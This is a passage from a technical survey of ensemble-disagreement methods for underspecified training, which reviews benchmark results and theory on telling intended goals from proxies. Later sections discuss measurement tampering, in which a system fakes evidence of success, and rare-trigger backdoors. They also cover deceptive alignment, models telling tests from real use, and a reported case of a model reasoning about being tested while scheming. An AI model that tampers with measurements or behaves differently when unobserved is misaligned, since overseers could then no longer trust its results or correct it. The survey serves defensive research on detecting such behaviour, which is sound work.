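| Best single head, chosen by an oracle | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The hundred heads brought no improvement until people supplied labels. Ten labels per dataset added 2.7 points in one case and 1.3 in the other. The oracle's figures in the last row suggest that the hundred included better heads than the weighting could identify, but the best of a hundred heads will look good partly by luck. If every head were truly right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the best of a hundred would typically score about 93% on a test of 100 comparisons. Luck should account for less than that here because the heads share nearly all of their network. Even so, the oracle's figures probably overstate how well the best head would do on new comparisons.

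Heads that share a network also tend to share errors. Lee, Williams and colleagues tested this kind of ensemble on two sets of human choices, one favoring helpful responses and the other favoring harmless ones. On the harmlessness set, a model they fine-tuned for harmlessness made the preferred choice 73.3% of the time. The hundred heads with equal weights scored 50.9%, and the better of two reweighted versions scored 57.7%. If harmlessness was the intended goal, no weighting they tried came close to it. When every head gives the worse response a higher score, no weighting can correct the comparison, because every weighted average will also favor the worse response.

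Reweighting gave no further improvement on four other text and image datasets, which the researchers attribute to the new data being about as ambiguous as the training data. It did help on Camelyon17, where a classifier must recognize tumors in tissue images from a hospital it has not seen before. Reweighting did better than fine-tuning with four or eight labeled images, but worse with more. Unlike fine-tuning, which can learn a new rule, reweighting can only combine the rules the ensemble's members already have.

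HyRe's accuracy on Camelyon17 was 75.2%, while Lee and colleagues reported 90.4% for DivDis, training the heads to disagree on unlabeled images from a hospital outside the training data. The comparison is rough because the two papers differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the other evidence that a hundred heads do not make up for missing information about the new setting.

### When pushing members apart hurts

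Ensembles have been used for much longer to improve accuracy by averaging, and their designers have often tried to make the members more varied. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, to find out when this works. They used four measures of disagreement and varied how strongly training encouraged or discouraged it.

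Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles made of small networks. Among 134 ensembles made of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three large networks was 71.49% accurate. Moderate encouragement lowered accuracy to 71.10% and stronger encouragement to 70.16%.

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the members are already right. Large networks are confident and correct on most photographs. When two networks both give the right answer with near certainty, they can only be made to differ if one becomes less sure or changes its answer. Small networks make more mistakes, so they can gain more when their mistakes stop coinciding. They checked which photographs the pressure to differ affected most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them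 correctly.

The result from Abe and colleagues does not refute the case for diverse ensembles. They encouraged members to disagree on the labeled training data, and they evaluated the ensemble's average prediction rather than its best member. DivDis and D-BAT encourage disagreement on a separate pool of data, where members must sometimes disagree if they are to represent different candidates. Abe and colleagues also note that earlier successes with diverse ensembles used either small networks or additional data.

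The same problem can arise on part of a pool, though. As the earlier example with four pictures showed, D-BAT's penalty also encourages disagreement on pictures where all the cues agree. The more of these pictures a pool contains, the more the penalty works against accuracy.

Abe and colleagues also built more than a thousand ensembles from networks with different designs. Mixing designs helped slightly when the networks were similarly accurate. But the best ensembles consisted of the most accurate networks available, even though those networks gave very similar answers. Benoit and colleagues similarly found that changing the network helped far more than adding members.

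### Averages of wrong rules

Averaging can give good answers even when no member has learned the intended goal. Rubinstein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper whose title states the idea, *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The simplest version takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose three members rely on three different proxies. Each is right on 70% of new yes/no questions, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right when at least two members are right, which happens with probability

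0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The vote is right 78.4% of the time, although every member follows the wrong rule. With 21 such members, the vote is right 97.4% of the time. This probably explains part of SED's gain on ImageNet-R, where averaging 50 members helped even though SED's best member was no better than the best members of other ensembles.

Averaging works only if each proxy remains somewhat informative. In the four-cue pool, the background, lighting and watermark rules each match the animal rule on exactly half the pictures. A majority vote among the three also matches it on exactly half, so the vote is no better than any one of them.

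Averaging can also make a good ensemble perform worse. On four tasks with underspecified training data, Lee, Williams and colleagues found that the best single member had a lower error than the equal-weight average. If one member has learned something close to the intended goal, averaging its answers with the others' can make them less accurate. The choice between averaging the members and using just one therefore depends on whether any member has learned a good approximation of the intended goal, which designers cannot know without labels.

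If every member is wrong on the same 5% of yes/no questions, neither a majority vote nor the best member can be right more than 95% of the time, however many members there are. Those questions also won't appear among the disputed inputs that people label, because the members all give the same answer to them.

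## Which differences can the unlabeled data reveal?

The members of an ensemble may agree on an input because they all share a mistake. They may also agree because the unlabeled pool held nothing like that input, so training never pushed them to differ on it. The definitions that Lee and colleagues use for DivDis include this limit. They start with every function whose error on the training distribution is below a small threshold, then sort those functions into classes. Two functions f and g belong to the same class if

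f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the pool

The ensemble is meant to approximate this set of classes, not the full set of functions. Candidates in the same class are indistinguishable. The DivDis, D-BAT and ACE losses depend only on the hypotheses' predictions on the training data and the pool, so replacing one candidate with another from its class leaves each loss unchanged if both make their predictions with the same confidence. Labeling pool inputs doesn't distinguish them either, because any label that contradicts one candidate also contradicts the other.

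### Sixteen rules in one class

Suppose the four-cue pool has no photographs in which the background and the lighting both contradict the animal. It then lacks cows on sand at night and camels on grass in daylight, with or without a watermark, so four of the 14 mixed arrangements are missing. The other ten allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of answers, so the 16,384 candidates fall into 1,024 classes of 16.

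The animal rule shares its class with 15 proxies. One is a majority vote among animal, background and lighting, which differs from the animal rule only on the four missing arrangements. Another, the outvote rule, differs on only two of them. Nine of the 16 candidates, including the animal rule, have a consistent direction, so ruling out the other seven as too strange still leaves eight proxies.

Adding hypotheses to the ensemble cannot split a class. An ensemble of 1,024 could have one member from each class, and a 1,025th would give the same pool answers as an existing member. Ten labels, one for each remaining arrangement, would identify the right class. But the chosen hypothesis could be any of the 16 candidates in that class, including the one that is wrong on all four missing arrangements. If all 16 arrangements were equally common in use, that hypothesis would be wrong on a quarter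 of its inputs, despite matching all ten labels.

The gap in the pool also makes the method appear to need fewer hypotheses and labels than it does. The number of hypotheses needed to be sure of including the intended goal falls from 16,384 to 1,024, and the number of labels needed to identify it falls from 14 to ten. If the pool contained only the two training arrangements, all 16,384 candidates would be in one class, so any single hypothesis would count as covering the intended goal and there would be no disagreements to label.

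Lee and colleagues suggest viewing the pool as specifying the differences that matter most to the designers. That is reasonable if the pool covers the situations in which people will use the system, since a difference that never affects an answer in use does no harm. It is much less reasonable if the designers collect the pool before they know what those situations will be.

A similar limit applies even when all the data have labels. Invariant learning trains on labeled data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features that have the same relationship with the label in all of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that if the misleading features do not vary detectably between environments, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If the misleading features do vary detectably, and in enough different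 directions, a finite amount of data can be enough. In one setting the paper analyzes, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how differently the environments shift the misleading features. Doubling γ therefore cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter.

The paper predicts that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones, and the same is probably true of unlabeled pools. If the source never produced the missing arrangements, ten thousand more photographs from it would leave the 16 candidates indistinguishable, but a single photograph of a cow on sand at night would split them in half.

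### Disagreement outside the pool

Hypotheses may still disagree on inputs that the pool lacks. If the pool has no pictures of cows on sand at night, no term in the loss covers them, but a network's output for such a picture depends on the same parameters as its outputs for other pictures. A hypothesis that sorts by animal would probably answer "yes", and one that sorts by background would probably answer "no". Designers who kept both hypotheses running after deployment could notice the disagreement when such a picture arrived.

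This depends on luck, however. Compare two ensembles, one with the animal and background rules and the other with the majority and background rules. They give identical answers on every training and pool picture, so they have the same loss, and the same labels would lead people to choose the first member of each. On a picture of a cow on sand at night, the animal and background rules disagree, but the majority and background rules both wrongly answer "no". Designers cannot tell from the training and pool answers which ensemble they have.

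A larger ensemble is more likely to reveal a disagreement only if the learning method sometimes produces each answer. Suppose every hypothesis comes from the right class but has a 95% chance of answering "no" to a cow on sand at night, independently of the others. Two hypotheses would disagree 9.5% of the time, and at least two of 20 would disagree 64% of the time. If the chance of "no" were 99.9%, at least two of 20 would disagree only 2% of the time. Heads that share a network are unlikely to be independent, so the true figures for DivDis would probably be lower.

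A single model's uncertainty is not a reliable warning either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) examines methods that ask people to label the inputs on which a model is least certain. In its toy example, one feature determines the label and a misleading feature is strongly correlated with it, so most training points lie near a diagonal line and very few lie in the regions away from it, where the two features conflict. A model that has learned the misleading feature can be highly confident in those regions and still be wrong, in which case these methods would not ask people to label the points that would expose the mistake.

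### The right inputs in the wrong proportions

Even when the unlabeled pool contains inputs on which the intended goal and a proxy disagree, how common those inputs are affects what the ensemble learns. Benoit and colleagues prove this for the two-dimensional toy problem with straight-line boundaries. The intended goal separates left from right and the proxy separates top from bottom, so they disagree in the two quarters of the square that hold no training data.

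Benoit and colleagues assume that the first hypothesis learns the proxy, then work out the second hypothesis that each loss produces. They compare D-BAT with DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that also trains hypotheses one at a time, so that only the losses differ. If the intended goal and the proxy disagree on the whole pool, D-BAT's second hypothesis is the intended goal, while DivDis-Seq's is a diagonal line halfway between the two. If they disagree on half the pool, DivDis-Seq finds the intended goal and D-BAT finds the exact opposite of the proxy.

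The error that DivDis-Seq makes between these two cases follows from their proof. Its second hypothesis has to disagree with the proxy on half the pool. If the intended goal disagrees with the proxy on a larger share d, the line has to tilt away from the intended goal until the rate falls to a half. The angle of tilt θ satisfies

tan θ = 2 − 1/d

On inputs spread evenly over the square, the tilted line is wrong on a share (tan θ)/4.

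| Disagreement rate on the pool (d) | Tilt away from the intended goal | Error on the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0° | 0% |
| 60% | 18.4° | 8.3% |
| 75% | 33.7° | 16.7% |
| 90% | 41.6° | 22.2% |
| 100% | 45° | 25% |

A pool with more conflicts between the rules therefore makes DivDis-Seq less accurate in this range, although it gives people more evidence for telling the rules apart.

In theory, D-BAT fails more suddenly. If both hypotheses give firm answers, agreement on a single pool input makes D-BAT's penalty infinite. Once the pool includes inputs where the intended goal and the proxy agree, the hypothesis with the lowest penalty is the opposite of the proxy, which gets every training example wrong. Trained classifiers give probabilities instead, and in experiments by Benoit and colleagues, D-BAT's line turned gradually as the disagreement rate fell. Small neural networks trained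 with D-BAT learned the intended goal only when it always disagreed with the proxy on the pool.

Benoit and colleagues then used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, and the intended goal was to recognize the vehicle. They varied how often the digit and vehicle conflicted in the unlabeled pool. D-BAT did best when they always conflicted, and DivDis did best when they conflicted half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and neither adding hypotheses nor retuning the penalty made up for the loss. As conflicts became rare, both methods approached chance because classifying by digit and classifying by vehicle became harder to tell apart on the pool.

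The effect was smaller on the celebrity photographs, with hair color as the intended goal and gender as the proxy.

| Disagreement rate on the pool | D-BAT accuracy | DivDis-Seq accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Raising the conflict rate from 50% to 100% changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction, while removing all the conflicts lowered it by at least eight points. On this dataset, having some conflicts in the pool mattered much more than having the ideal proportion. But the experiment tested no rate between zero and 50%, the range where the conflict rate would fall for a proxy that usually matches the intended goal.

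### One pool, two networks

The disagreement rate that matters for D-BAT is between the intended goal and whichever rule the first hypothesis learns. Networks of different designs may learn different rules from the same training data, so an unlabeled pool that suits one network may be useless for another. Benoit and colleagues built an experiment to demonstrate this.

The intended goal was a split of the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, as in their agreement-score test, but they used two of the labelings from Atanov and colleagues as proxies. A simple fully connected network favored one of them, and ResNet18, a network designed for images, favored the other. The training set contained about 12,000 photographs on which the intended goal and both proxies agreed.

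Benoit and colleagues prepared two pools of about 24,000 photographs. In one, the intended goal always contradicted the simple network's proxy and matched ResNet18's proxy half the time. The other pool swapped the two proxies. They trained D-BAT with two hypotheses on each pool and repeated the experiment with a vision transformer (another common design for images) in place of the simple network.

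| Proxy that the intended goal always contradicts in the pool | Accuracy of the other network | Accuracy of ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The simple network's | 89.2% (simple network) | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's | 55.4% (simple network) | 77.0% |
| The transformer's | 76.4% (transformer) | 58.1% |
| ResNet18's | 68.1% (transformer) | 79.0% |

With the first pool, the simple network's first hypothesis learned a proxy that was wrong on every pool photograph, so a second hypothesis that always disagreed with it was right on all of them. ResNet18's first hypothesis was right on half of the same photographs, so a second hypothesis that always disagreed with it would also be right on only half. Changing the pool but not the training data reversed which network did better.

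Benoit and colleagues compare this construction to an adversarial attack because they chose the photographs using detailed knowledge of what each network would learn. An ordinary pool is unlikely to produce such a clean reversal. They tested only D-BAT, but they expect DivDis to behave similarly. The experiment still shows that designers cannot judge a pool from the pictures alone.

Labeling a small random sample of the pool could provide an estimate of how often the first hypothesis disagrees with the intended goal. With 100 labels, the estimate would usually be within about 10 percentage points of the true rate. Benoit and colleagues suggest using an estimate of this rate to combine the two losses, or collecting a pool with a suitable rate. But the estimate applies only to the rule that the first hypothesis learned, and with thousands of proxies, other candidates may disagree with the intended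 goal at very different rates.

### Training with a lower bound

ACE was designed for cases where the exact rate is unknown. Daniels and colleagues compared it with DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets, including Waterbirds-CC, the celebrity photographs and pairs of sentences. Each dataset had two rules that always agreed in training. Daniels and colleagues varied the pool so that the rules disagreed on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its inputs, and measured how well the two heads matched the two rules.

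ACE assumes a lower bound, b, on the disagreement rate. With b set to 10%, it did better than the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With b at 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at a true rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE thus works on a wider range of pools than the other two, but designers still need a bound that is no higher than the true rate and fairly close to it.

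The ideal disagreement rate for DivDis is 50% only if at least one of the two rules answers "yes" half the time. If the rules answer "yes" on shares a and c of the pool, their answers can be independent only when they disagree at a rate of a(1 − c) + c(1 − a). In the celebrity pool with a true disagreement rate of 75%, this formula also gives 75%, so the pool suited DivDis even though its rate was not 50%.

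Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE and DivDis with the original Waterbirds training set, in which a few images have mismatched backgrounds. ACE, with b at 50%, recognized birds with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for DivDis. ACE's other head classified backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. ACE therefore came closer to finding both rules, but designers who wanted only the bird rule would have gained little by choosing it over DivDis.

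When there are more than two rules, Daniels and colleagues count the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. This share can be high even if some of the rules are nearly identical. In the full four-cue pool, at least two of the four single-cue rules disagree on 14 of the 16 arrangements, or 87.5%. Adding the outvote rule leaves the share at 87.5%, although that rule differs from the animal rule on only 12.5% of arrangements.

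ACE estimates the rate from how its loss changes with b. As long as b is below the true rate, the algorithm can choose pool inputs on which the two rules really disagree, and the average loss stays low. If the true rate is 25% and b is 50%, half the chosen inputs are ones on which the rules agree. The loss still penalizes matching answers on those inputs, so either at least one head departs from its rule or the loss is high. Daniels and colleagues found that this rise in loss was a very strong signal of the true rate on artificial pictures and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds-CC and the celebrity photographs.

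Those datasets had two prominent rules. With many candidates, a low loss could mean only that the heads found some pair of rules that disagrees often enough. In the four-cue example, the animal and background rules allow b to reach 50% without any extra loss. Designers who followed the method would therefore raise b to at least 50%, and two heads trained with that bound could not represent the animal and outvote rules while keeping the pool loss low. The method estimates how often some learnable pair of rules can disagree, which may be much more often than the intended goal and an important proxy disagree.

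### Disagreement over irrelevant features

A second reason why adding new kinds of input to the pool does not always help is that the models can disagree over unrelated features, a limitation that Daniels and colleagues acknowledge.

For example, suppose half the pool pictures have a white border, which none of the training pictures had. Two heads could both sort by background, except that one reverses its answer when there is a border. Both would be perfect on the training data but disagree on half the pool. Labels for the disputed pictures would show that the heads were often wrong, but neither head would be any closer to sorting by animal.

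The border also acts as a fifth cue, which raises the number of candidates from 16,384 to about 1.07 billion. Most of the new candidates treat identical scenes differently depending on the border. These differences would not appear in a pool without the border, but including it creates many more ways to achieve low losses.

Daniels and colleagues suggest adding methods that reduce the difference between a network's internal features for training inputs and those for pool inputs. This could stop a head from using the border, but it could also remove useful information if the pool differs from the training set because it contains the conflicts that designers want to find.

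### Tampered measurements

The test closest to supervising an AI agent concerns measurement tampering, in which a system makes the evidence of success look good without achieving the desired outcome. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets for studying it. Each has a trusted set, where the measurements are always correct, and an untrusted set, where some have been tampered with.

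In the first dataset, each example is short Python code in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. The code may remove the diamond but leave a hard rock and rewrite the functions that report the shininess and the description. All three measurements are then positive although the diamond is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive.

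The intended goal is to detect whether the diamond is still there, and the proxy is to detect whether all the measurements are positive. The two agree on the 5,000 trusted training examples but differ on the fake positives, which make up 10% of the 20,000 untrusted examples. Another 40% of the untrusted examples are real positives, and in another 15% the measurements contradict one another.

The second dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit. In some, the system deceives an auditor instead of earning the profit. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, calling the bank and examining transactions. About 500 of the 3,825 training stories are fake positives.

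Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on these two datasets, using the untrusted examples without their measurements as the unlabeled data. They set ACE's lower bound at 10%, close to the actual rate, and had it look for disagreement in only one direction, where the measurements are good but the outcome is bad. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

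They compared these methods with two baselines, a classifier trained only on the trusted examples and a model's own prediction that all the measurements would be positive. A stronger comparison was probing for evidence of tamper, a method from Roger and colleagues. It trains a simple classifier on a network's internal features to distinguish untrusted examples with contradictory measurements from trusted examples. Contradictory measurements suggest that somebody tried to tamper and only partly succeeded, so these examples serve as labeled evidence of tampering.

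Probing scored highest, at 0.985 on the diamond dataset and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds and did much better than the baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but scored lower than ACE, particularly on the stories. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE could be useful against a system skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt, since probing relies on those traces.

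The trusted and untrusted examples also differed in difficulty. The trusted code used only 29 easy templates, while the untrusted code used those and 76 harder ones. GPT-4 wrote the trusted stories in deliberately simple language. A head could therefore have learned to disagree over coding patterns or writing style. ACE's scores suggest this was not a serious problem here, but Daniels and colleagues warn that such shifts may make hypotheses disagree even where the intended goal and the proxy agree.

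Disagreement on 10% of untrusted examples was enough for ACE to separate one proxy from the intended goal in text, given an accurate bound and a known direction of disagreement. In the diamond dataset, that rate meant about 2,000 untrusted examples on which the two rules differed, far more than a designer might find in practice. Roger and colleagues chose how often each kind of example appeared, and they do not expect fake positives to be common in reality. If only one untrusted example in a thousand were a fake positive, the pool would contain 20 of them, but a bound of 10% would still require 2,000 disagreements.

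Daniels and colleagues did not test ACE on the other two datasets, which had lower rates. In one, a classifier has to decide whether a piece of text meets a condition, and 2% of the training examples are fake positives. In the other, it has to decide whether a program is correct, and 5% of the untrusted examples are wrong programs that pass every test. Roger and colleagues found that their own methods worked less well on both, but the lower rates may not be the reason, because the datasets were also harder in other ways.

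The diamond experiment also doesn't show whether ACE can detect a kind of tampering that is missing from the pool. Roger and colleagues made eight variants of the dataset, each without a random quarter of the harder actions. They removed the same actions from the test examples, so a classifier never had to judge a kind of tampering that the pool lacked. Keeping those actions in the test would show whether the classifier had learned to detect the diamond or only to recognize tampering it had already encountered.

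## What if a proxy departs from the intended goal only under a rare trigger?

If the trigger had appeared in one in ten thousand examples, the intended goal and the proxy in the diamond dataset would have disagreed on about two untrusted examples instead of 2,000, with a 14% chance of disagreeing on none.

### Is the trigger in the pool at all?

Suppose the n inputs in the pool are independent draws from the setting where people will use the system. Each one misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so the pool contains at least one triggered input with probability

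P = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

At a trigger rate of one in ten thousand, a pool of 1,000 inputs has a 9.5% chance of containing a triggered input, and a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 inputs, or roughly 3/ε for any small trigger rate ε.

If there are many proxies, designers need every trigger to appear. The probability that at least one trigger is missing is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is missing (the union bound). For 1,000 triggers that each appear at rate ε, that sum is 1,000 × (1 − ε)^n after n examples. If ε is one in 100,000, the sum falls to 5% when n is ln(20,000)/ε, or about 990,000.

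| Trigger rate | Pool for a 95% chance of one trigger | Pool for a 95% chance of all 1,000 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 99,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 990,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 9.9 million |

The required pool only about triples when the number of triggers rises from one to 1,000, but it grows tenfold when every trigger becomes ten times rarer. Unlabeled inputs are often inexpensive, so collecting a million photographs or chat messages may be realistic. But a thousand frames from one video are far less likely to include a trigger than a thousand independent draws, and a trigger may be rarer in the inputs designers collect than in those the system receives in use.

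A trigger too rare to appear in the pool can still cause mistakes in use. Suppose people labeled 30,000 random inputs and found the system right on all of them. At 95% confidence, its error rate could still be as high as one in ten thousand. If it then answered 30 million requests, it could make 3,000 mistakes.

### A single triggered input barely changes the loss

Even when the pool contains the trigger, training may do almost nothing to make the hypotheses disagree on it. The outvote rule from the four-cue example follows the animal unless the other three cues all contradict it. Suppose exactly one picture in a pool of 10,000 meets that condition. The table shows the pool penalty when the first hypothesis is the animal rule. As in the earlier four-picture example, each hypothesis gives its own answer a probability of 0.9. The background contradicts the animal on half the pool, and ACE uses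 its single ranked list.

| Second hypothesis | Pictures on which it differs from the animal rule | DivDis (MI) | D-BAT | ACE, b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal again | 0 | 1.0000 | 1.7148 | 2.4079 |
| Outvote, with a rare trigger | 1 | 0.9986 | 1.7146 | 2.4057 |
| Background | 5,000 | 0 | 0.9566 | 0.2107 |

All three losses treat the outvote rule as almost an exact copy of the animal rule. With b at 10%, ACE requires 1,000 disagreements, but these two rules disagree on only one picture. The loss penalizes them for agreeing on the other 999. Replacing a copy with the background rule lowers ACE's penalty a thousand times as much as replacing it with the outvote rule.

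Designers could lower b to one in ten thousand, so that ACE requires only one disagreement in the pool. But a confident disagreement on any of the 10,000 pictures would then meet this requirement, and nothing in the loss would favor the triggered one. Training in batches of 64 inputs also causes rounding problems. The version of ACE with a separate quota for each pattern rounds its quota down to zero, so the penalty disappears. The formula that Daniels and colleagues give for the ranked list rounds up to one disagreement per batch, which forces about 156 disagreements in each pass through the pool, where only one is real. The lowest true rate in their main comparison was 10%, a thousand times the rate here.

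The hypotheses might still disagree on the triggered picture for another reason. The animal and background rules give different answers for a cow on sand at night without a watermark, so an ensemble containing both would flag this picture, which triggers the outvote rule. But it is one of 5,000 disputed inputs. If people labeled 16 of them at random, they would have a 0.3% chance of including it. They would need to label 4,750 to have a 95% chance.

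Adding a lighting head and a watermark head would not bring the picture to people's attention, because the heads would split three to one on it and active querying ranks such splits below even splits.

### When each label removes only one proxy

Suppose there are 1,000 proxies, and each differs from the intended goal on just one pool input, a different one for each proxy. A label on any of those inputs eliminates only one proxy, so 990 remain after ten labels, and people need 1,000 labels to eliminate every proxy. The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of candidates, M. If each label could eliminate half the remaining candidates, the number would grow with the logarithm of M, and ten labels would be enough.

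In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) measure how much of this structure a set of rules has by its *star number*. This is the largest s for which there are s inputs and a central rule such that, for each input, some other rule in the set differs from the central rule on that input and on none of the other s − 1. If the central rule is the intended goal, people have to label all s inputs to rule out these other rules.

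In the four-cue example, the star number is 14, because each of the 14 mixed arrangements has a proxy that differs from the intended goal only on that arrangement. Among the 166 candidates with a consistent direction, the star number is 10, with "at least three of the four cues" as the central rule. The disagreement coefficient of the full set was also 14. Hanneke and Yang prove that the maximum of this coefficient over all input distributions always equals the star number.

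Some infinite sets of rules have a tiny star number. If every rule answers "yes" above some cut-off on a line and "no" below it, the star number is two, and people can find the cut-off by repeated halving. If every rule instead answers "yes" only between two points on the line, the star number is infinite. This is because a central rule can answer "no" at every point under consideration, while for each point another rule answers "yes" only in a tiny interval around it.

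Ruling out narrow intervals makes the star number finite again. If the line has length 1 and every interval is at least w wide, the star number lies between about 2/w and 2/w + 2. For a minimum width of 1%, that is between 200 and 202, and for 0.01% it is at least 20,000. When inputs are spread evenly along the line, an interval's width equals its trigger rate, so allowing rarer triggers increases the number of labels people may need.

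Hanneke and Yang turn this into a limit on every active-learning method. Let e be the error rate that designers are willing to accept. Even with perfectly reliable labels, the number of labels needed in the worst case is at least proportional to the smaller of the star number and 1/e. If the star number is infinite and the accepted error is one in ten thousand, that means at least on the order of 10,000 labels. For a simple set of rules, labeling randomly chosen inputs would work about as well, so choosing inputs cleverly would help little.

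This limit is for the least favorable distribution of inputs, and a particular pool may be much easier. A method counts as successful if its final rule is wrong on less than a share e of inputs, so it can succeed without ruling out any proxy whose trigger is rarer than that. This standard is sensible when all errors are equally harmful, but not when a single error could be disastrous.

### Comparing the system with a freshly learned rule

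The results are more encouraging if designers can wait and check the system's answer when a triggered input arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyze this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses an ordinary rule from some class of rules, and a trigger input is then drawn at random. The attacker next picks an altered rule from the same class, which must differ from the ordinary rule on the trigger input but on at most a share ε of all inputs. A defender receives either the ordinary rule with a random input or the altered rule with the trigger input, and has to work out which.

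To check the rule's answer on a particular input, the defender collects the rule's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new rule from them, and compares the two rules' answers on the input being checked. This requires no human labeling. A sample that small has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any input where the altered rule departs from the ordinary one, so the new rule is usually learned only from ordinary answers. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

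How well this works depends on the complexity of the class, measured by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. It is 14 for all the four-cue candidates and six for those with a consistent direction. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible chance of success is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

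where Θ means that the chance of failure is proportional to d · ε, up to constant factors. The proof's strategy fails with a probability of at most about 15 · d · ε, given enough repeats. The table works this out, with "no guarantee" where the bound is no better than guessing.

| VC dimension (d) | ε = 1 in 1,000 | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
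| 100 | no guarantee | 15% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 15% |

A rarer trigger is harder to find in a pool but easier to recognize when it appears. The defender can learn from more examples without encountering the trigger, so the new rule matches the ordinary one more closely. The guarantee is weak for large networks. A network that can fit any labeling of a million photographs has a VC dimension of at least a million, so this bound would beat guessing only for triggers rarer than about one in 30 million. A network's inductive bias might make the method work far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

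The theorem also assumes that the trigger is drawn at random. In the four-cue example, suppose the system follows the outvote rule and its trigger is so rare that no sampled picture meets it. The system's answers on the sample then fit both the animal rule and the outvote rule, so the new rule will expose the trigger only if the learning method happens to prefer the animal rule. The theorem still holds, because a randomly drawn trigger would hardly ever land on such a rare picture, but there is no reason to expect a proxy that arises in training to have a random trigger.

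Christiano and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They are concerned with deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. They consider defenses that also rely on learning "unsatisfying", because learning would have produced the deceptive behavior. A second system trained on similar data might learn the same behavior.

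Computing power also limits the defender. The exact strategy takes exponential time, although an efficient version exists for every class that has an efficient learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction used in the proof, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

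A defender who examines how a rule reaches its answer may not need to learn a second rule. If the rule is a decision tree with evenly distributed yes/no inputs, the defender can count the questions the tree asks about an input. Few random inputs reach the end of a long chain of questions, so a long chain is a sign of a rare exception. Christiano and colleagues would like similar methods for other kinds of model but say there are few examples so far.

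### Triggers that no test can contain

Some triggers never appear in any pool that designers can test on. Their rate ε is then zero, and so is the chance of drawing one in n samples, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, for any n. For example, a pool collected this year contains no references to next year's events, and it may contain no inputs that show the system is not being tested. A proxy that departs from the intended goal only outside tests matches it on every test input, so more hypotheses and more labels would not help.

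To follow such a proxy, a system must be able to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can do this. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each record was. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

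The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families. OpenAI's scores, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.83 over three models. The four models with open weights scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

The models were partly detecting the style of the records. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the assistant's side of a real conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every model they asked judged conversations with Claude models to be more like real use. The real records also came from public collections, which may not resemble the requests that any one company receives.

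Asking a model directly also reveals little about whether it would think about tests unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition if models answer honestly, an assumption the paper did not test. They cite other evidence that models sometimes think about tests unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Recognizing a test is only a precondition for a proxy of this kind, and these scores do not show that any model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it.

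Testers may catch such a system if it sometimes mistakes a test for real use. If it mistook 5% of test inputs for real use and departed from the intended goal on all of those, 59 test inputs would have a 95% chance of including at least one departure. If it departed only when it was nearly certain that an input was real, and made that mistake on one test input in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 inputs for the same chance. They would still have to recognize the bad answer when it appeared.

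### Conditional behavior after deliberate training

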